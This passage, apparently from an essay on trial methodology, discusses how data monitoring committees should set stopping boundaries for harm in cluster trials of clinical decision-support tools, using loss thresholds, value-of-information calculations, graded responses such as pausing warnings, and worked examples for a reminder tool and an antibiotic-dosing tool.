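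The third argument is that a harm the trial misses will spread to every clinic that uses the tool. A tool that raises the risk of a bad outcome from 2% to 3% causes 45 extra bad outcomes in the example trial. In a network that sees 400,000 patients a year, as Penda does, it would cause 4,000 a year. However, scale also increases the loss when a committee wrongly ends the trial of a beneficial tool. A tool that lowers the risk from 2% to 1% would prevent 4,000 bad outcomes a year in the same network.

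Rolling out a harmful tool may be a longer-lasting mistake than stopping the trial of a good one, though. After a rollout there is no control arm, so people could easily blame a rise of one percentage point on the season or on sicker patients. If a good tool fails its trial by chance, the developer can return with a new version within months, unless the failure has ruined the tool's reputation.

How far the rules should lean also depends on who has the tool during the trial. *Anscombe's Model for Sequential Clinical Trials Revisited* (2017) looks for the stopping rule that gives the best total result for all patients with a disease, including those outside the trial, who receive the standard treatment until it ends. The best boundary is asymmetric. Waiting hurts patients outside the trial only if the new treatment is better, so the asymmetry here should favour stopping early for benefit.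 The argument reverses if clinics outside the trial already use the tool, because waiting then hurts their patients if the tool is harmful.

### A threshold from two losses

The simplest way to turn these arguments into a rule is to put a size on each mistake. Let L_b be the loss from abandoning a good tool, L_h the loss from continuing with a bad one, and q the probability that the tool is harmful. Then

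expected loss from stopping = (1 − q) × L_b

expected loss from continuing = q × L_h

and stopping is better when

q > L_b / (L_b + L_h)

If L_h is four times L_b, the threshold is 20%. Zhou and Ji derive the same kind of threshold for stopping a trial. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) uses this kind of threshold to decide when to treat a patient, and describes it as a standard result.

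With a flat prior, each harm boundary corresponds to a probability of harm, so the formula can also be used in reverse to find the ratio between the two losses that a boundary implies.

| Harm boundary (z) | Probability of harm | Implied losses |
|---|---|---|
| −0.84 | 20% | Continuing a bad tool is 4 times as bad |
| 0 | 50% | Both mistakes are equally bad |
| 1.645 | 95% | Abandoning a good tool is 19 times as bad |
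| 3.29 | 99.95% | Abandoning a good tool is about 2,000 times as bad |

By this standard, even the lax boundary of 1.645 looks reckless. Most harm rules are based on a tolerated rate of false alarms rather than on losses. For instance, *Should I Stop or Should I Go* (2023) describes a harm test with an O'Brien–Fleming boundary that stops at most 5% of experiments in which the treatment is harmless on average. That 5% was not derived from the harm a missed signal would do.

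But a 20% threshold would be unworkable as a stopping rule. Under a flat or sceptical prior, the probability of harm is already 50% before any patient is enrolled, so the trial could never start. Even if the rule applied only from the first look, it would end 80% of trials of a tool with no effect at that look, and about a third of trials of a tool that halves the risk.

The formula leaves out the size of the effect. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) makes each loss proportional to the effect and multiplies the loss from a harmful policy by a weight K. With K = 4 and a flat prior, the threshold for dropping the tool rather than using it would then be a 29% probability of harm instead of 20%. The threshold is higher because the results at that point lean towards benefit, and the harms still compatible with them are smaller on average than the benefits.

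More seriously, the formula omits the value of further evidence. It treats "continue" as a final decision to keep using the tool, but the committee will meet again and can stop then. Zhou and Ji call this loss function naive because it ignores the cost of enrolling more patients and the gain from learning more.

### What further evidence is worth

The full solution is backward induction. The analyst finds the best decision for every possible final result, then works back one look at a time to the first, comparing the loss from stopping at each look with the average loss from continuing. Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026) computed the exact solution for trials with two arms and a yes-or-no outcome in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*. In their simulations, the optimal design needed 14 to 26 patients per arm on average, compared with 42 to 100 for the alternatives, but it had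 substantially lower power. A rule that minimises expected loss may therefore stop on evidence that would convince few people outside the trial.

A one-step version is enough to show what matters in the example trial. Suppose 45 patients in the tool arm and 30 in the control arm have had a bad outcome at the second look. Under the sceptical prior, the probability of harm is 87%, and the expected effect is a rise in risk of about half a percentage point. Continuing to the planned end would put another 3,000 patients in the tool arm and cause about 15 extra bad outcomes on average. In return, there is a small chance that the remaining data would show the tool to be good after all. The average gain per future patient is

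gain = τ × [φ(u) − u × (1 − Φ(u))], with u = μ / τ

where μ is the expected harm now, τ is the standard deviation of how far that expectation may move by the end of the trial (here 0.27 points), and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The gain comes to 3.7 avoided bad outcomes per 100,000 future patients. Continuing is therefore worthwhile only if more than about 400,000 patients would eventually get the tool in the event that it proves good.

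The next table repeats the calculation for different numbers of future patients. It gives the z at the second look above which stopping is better.

| Future patients | z towards harm | Probability of harm, sceptical prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 64% |
| 100,000 | 1.2 | 80% |
| 1 million | 1.9 | 91% |
| 10 million | 2.5 | 96% |

All these thresholds are far above 20%, and all are below the 3.23 needed to stop for benefit at the same look. With a million future patients, the boundary falls only from 1.9 to 1.5 if we count each bad outcome in the trial four times, because the patients did not choose the tool. It falls to about 1.0 if clinics elsewhere already use the tool for 400,000 patients a year and would drop it as soon as the trial stopped, because most of the harm from waiting then happens outside the trial.

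The calculation slightly understates the value of continuing because it ignores the option of stopping at the third look. It also assumes that clinics would adopt the tool if it looks better on balance at the end. If they insist on a statistically significant benefit, continuing is worth less, because a trial that has reached this point will almost never show one.

### Low-risk tools and the E-MOTIVE plan

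Hemming and colleagues doubt that most cluster trials need this kind of monitoring. They argue that these trials mostly test low-risk interventions and that overzealous monitoring of outcomes is likely to be as unhelpful as no monitoring. For riskier interventions, they expect the principles used in individually randomised trials to apply.

Hemming and colleagues' plan for the E-MOTIVE trial is an example of a strict, symmetric rule. All 80 facilities provided usual care for 11 months, then half switched to a package of measures for detecting and treating heavy bleeding after birth. Hemming and colleagues thought the package was unlikely to do any harm, so they decided not to monitor serious adverse events continuously. The committee would compare the arms once, after 75% of births. Because the baseline months supply half of the births, this is about halfway through the randomised period.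 The committee would see maternal deaths, intensive care admissions, and the main outcome with its components, each with a 99.9% confidence interval, which is equivalent to a z boundary of 3.29 for both harm and benefit.

This is less risky in E-MOTIVE than it would be in a smaller trial. If the main outcome affects 2% of births, the ICC is 0.01 and each facility's rate is as stable over time as Hemming and colleagues assumed, the planned look would have about a 55% chance of detecting a 25% relative increase in the outcome caused by the package. In the example trial, the same boundary has only a 5% chance at the second look of detecting a harm twice as large in relative terms. But even in E-MOTIVE, a boundary of 1.645 would raise the chance from 55% to about 96%, and about 42,000 women in the intervention arm would have given birth before anyone compared the arms. Hemming and colleagues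 acknowledge that the 99.9% method has not been validated in cluster trials, but this probably matters little with 80 facilities, since using the t distribution would raise the threshold only from 3.29 to 3.42.

Investigators can legitimately use the low-risk argument as a prior belief. Someone who thinks large harms are implausible should need more data before concluding that one exists. But the argument is a poor reason not to look for harm, because the assumption of low risk may be wrong, as the kidney-alert investigators concluded theirs was.

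### Overruling, reversals and unfinished trials

Clinicians' ability to overrule the tool is not a good reason for a strict harm boundary, because the trial's outcomes already include any protection this provides. In the mid-2024 Kenyan audit, clinicians kept more than half of the harmful recommendations. Overruling makes extreme harm less likely, but the smaller harm that remains is harder to detect with a strict boundary.

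Early trends can also reverse, as the atenolol trial showed. If the true effects of such tools follow the sceptical prior and z is exactly 1.645 towards harm at the second look of the example trial, there is about a 12% chance that the tool helps. If the trial continued to its end, z would fall below 1.645 about 44% of the time, but the results would favour the tool only about 3% of the time. So early trends often weaken but rarely reverse, which is a good reason to check a signal before ending the trial but a poor reason to keep exposing patients to the tool during the check.

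The hardest objection to answer is that a trial stopped on weak evidence can leave the tool in use elsewhere without settling whether it is safe. A trial that stops at that same z would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 points towards benefit to 2.2 points towards harm, and a vendor could fairly say that it proved nothing. As with a negative trend, the committee then has to weigh the interests of patients in the trial against those of patients elsewhere, and it is hard to justify using people who never agreed to take part to settle a question for other clinics.

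Clinics that already use the tool could switch it off at randomly chosen sites. This would not give the tool to anyone who would otherwise go without it, and could provide far more data than the original trial.

### Graded responses

A committee that sees a signal of harm can end the trial, but it can also ask for extra checks of data and case records, hide the tool's warnings for a time, or suspend the tool at a single site. The committee should require less evidence for responses that would do less damage if the tool is actually good.

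Suppose the investigators in the example trial hide the warnings for two weeks. About 800 patients who would have had the tool are treated without it. If the tool cuts the risk from 2% to 1%, the pause leads to 8 extra bad outcomes, and if the tool raises the risk to 3%, the pause prevents 8. The two losses are equal, so the simple formula gives a threshold of 50%. If harm counts four times as much, the threshold falls to 20%, which makes sense for a decision that the committee can undo two weeks later.

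A pause can do more harm, however, if a large network is waiting for the result. If the network has 400,000 patients a year and the tool is good, a two-week delay means about 150 more bad outcomes. The threshold then rises to 95%, or a z of 1.645 with a flat prior. Frequent pauses would also annoy clinicians and might lead them to ignore the tool. A reasonable threshold for a pause is therefore between 50% and 95%, depending mainly on how many people are waiting for the tool.

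If the investigators hide the warnings immediately, the pause also gives the committee better evidence without exposing new patients to the tool, because the outcomes of about 1,600 patients still in follow-up arrive during it. The committee can then recalculate z and end the trial only if it is still above 1.645. The next table shows the effect of this second check for each look separately. In it, the harmful tool raises the risk from 2% to 3%.

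| Look | Harmless tool: pause | Harmless tool: trial ends | Harmful tool: pause | Harmful tool: trial ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.7% | 26% | 21% |
| 2 | 5% | 2.7% | 49% | 45% |

At the second look, waiting for the outstanding outcomes nearly halves the false alarms but lowers the chance of stopping a trial of a harmful tool only from 49% to 45%. Raising the boundary to 2.26 would cut the false alarms further, to 1.2%, but would lower that chance to 26%.

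Suspending the tool at one site makes sense when a problem seems local, such as a faulty installation. One clinic has so few patients that the decision will usually depend more on the case records than on z.

### Binding rules or the committee's judgement

A binding rule prevents a committee from explaining away results it does not like and lets the investigators calculate error rates in advance. Judgement lets the committee use information outside the z-value, such as missing outcomes, case severity or a result from another trial. Grant and colleagues, who reviewed the literature and interviewed experienced committee members, treat formal statistics as one consideration among several. They found that committees usually decide by consensus, and that most people think committees should advise and the trial's organisers should make the decision. They also recommend that a committee know in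 advance which decisions it can make.

The latest guidance, FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), is a draft from the International Council for Harmonisation, which coordinates rules for medicines between countries. It recommends that investigators specify their stopping rules in advance, preferably using methods that let a committee depart from them. For futility, it recommends non-binding rules. The draft discusses stopping rules for efficacy and futility but has no separate rule for harm. A harm boundary can also be non-binding, but each time a committee ignores one, patients get less protection than the protocol set out.

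The FDA's guidance on monitoring committees covers medical devices as well as drugs. It strongly recommends a committee when patients are at risk of death or serious illness, and says the committee should see both effectiveness and safety results. It warns that a committee may be of little use in a short trial that enrols quickly, and suggests planned pauses or an independent monitor if oversight is still critical. This advice applies to the example trial, which enrols for only 11 weeks. The FDA still listed both documents as drafts in mid-2026, and neither will be binding when final.

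For software, the best compromise is probably to make the pause automatic and leave the rest to the committee. When z crosses the pause boundary, the trial's independent statistician tells a designated person to hide the warnings the same day, without revealing the results by arm. The committee then has two weeks to decide whether to restore them, and must record its reasons. According to King & Spalding, the FDA advises sponsors to act immediately on safety concerns but also to talk to the agency before suspending a trial. Investigators whose trials the FDA oversees should therefore agree on the automatic pause with the agency when they write the protocol.

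### Boundaries for a low-risk and a high-risk tool

Suppose investigators plan two trials with the example trial's design. The first tests a tool that reminds clinicians when a patient's routine blood pressure check is overdue. No clinic outside the trial uses it, and switching it off returns everyone to how they worked before. The second tests a tool that recommends antibiotics and doses for children. Hundreds of clinics already use it, and the patients' families were not asked for consent.

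| | Overdue-check reminder | Antibiotic advice |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for benefit (z at the four looks) | 5.51, 3.23, 2.35, 2.01 | 5.51, 3.23, 2.35, 2.01 |
| Check data and case records | z above 1.645 | z above 1, or any serious case |
| Hide the warnings | Committee decides | Automatic if z is above 1.645 |
| End the trial for harm | z above 2.73, 2.26, 1.97, 1.82 | z still above 1.645 after the outstanding outcomes arrive |

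The benefit boundary is the same for both tools, because future patients need the same protection from a useless tool. For the reminder, the harm boundary gives a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole trial. This boundary is 2.26 at the second look, which the earlier calculation found to be right if about four million patients would eventually get a good version of the tool. A network with far fewer patients should use a lower boundary or accept that it is putting its own patients at greater risk to produce knowledge for others. Case review matters less for the reminder, since it is hard to see how a reminder about an overdue check could cause a death within two weeks.

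For the antibiotic tool, a boundary of 1.645 at the second look is right if there are about 425,000 future patients, or 1.7 million if each bad outcome in the trial is given four times the weight. The calculation would justify an even lower boundary if clinics already using the tool would withdraw it when the trial stopped, but they may not do so on weak evidence. The second check makes the result somewhat more convincing. A harmless tool has a one in six chance of triggering a check of the records at any single look, so the investigators need to have reviewers ready before the trial starts.

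Neither set of boundaries will reliably catch a rare but fatal error, so a single case, such as a tenfold overdose recommended for a child, is still enough reason to hide the dosing advice the same day.
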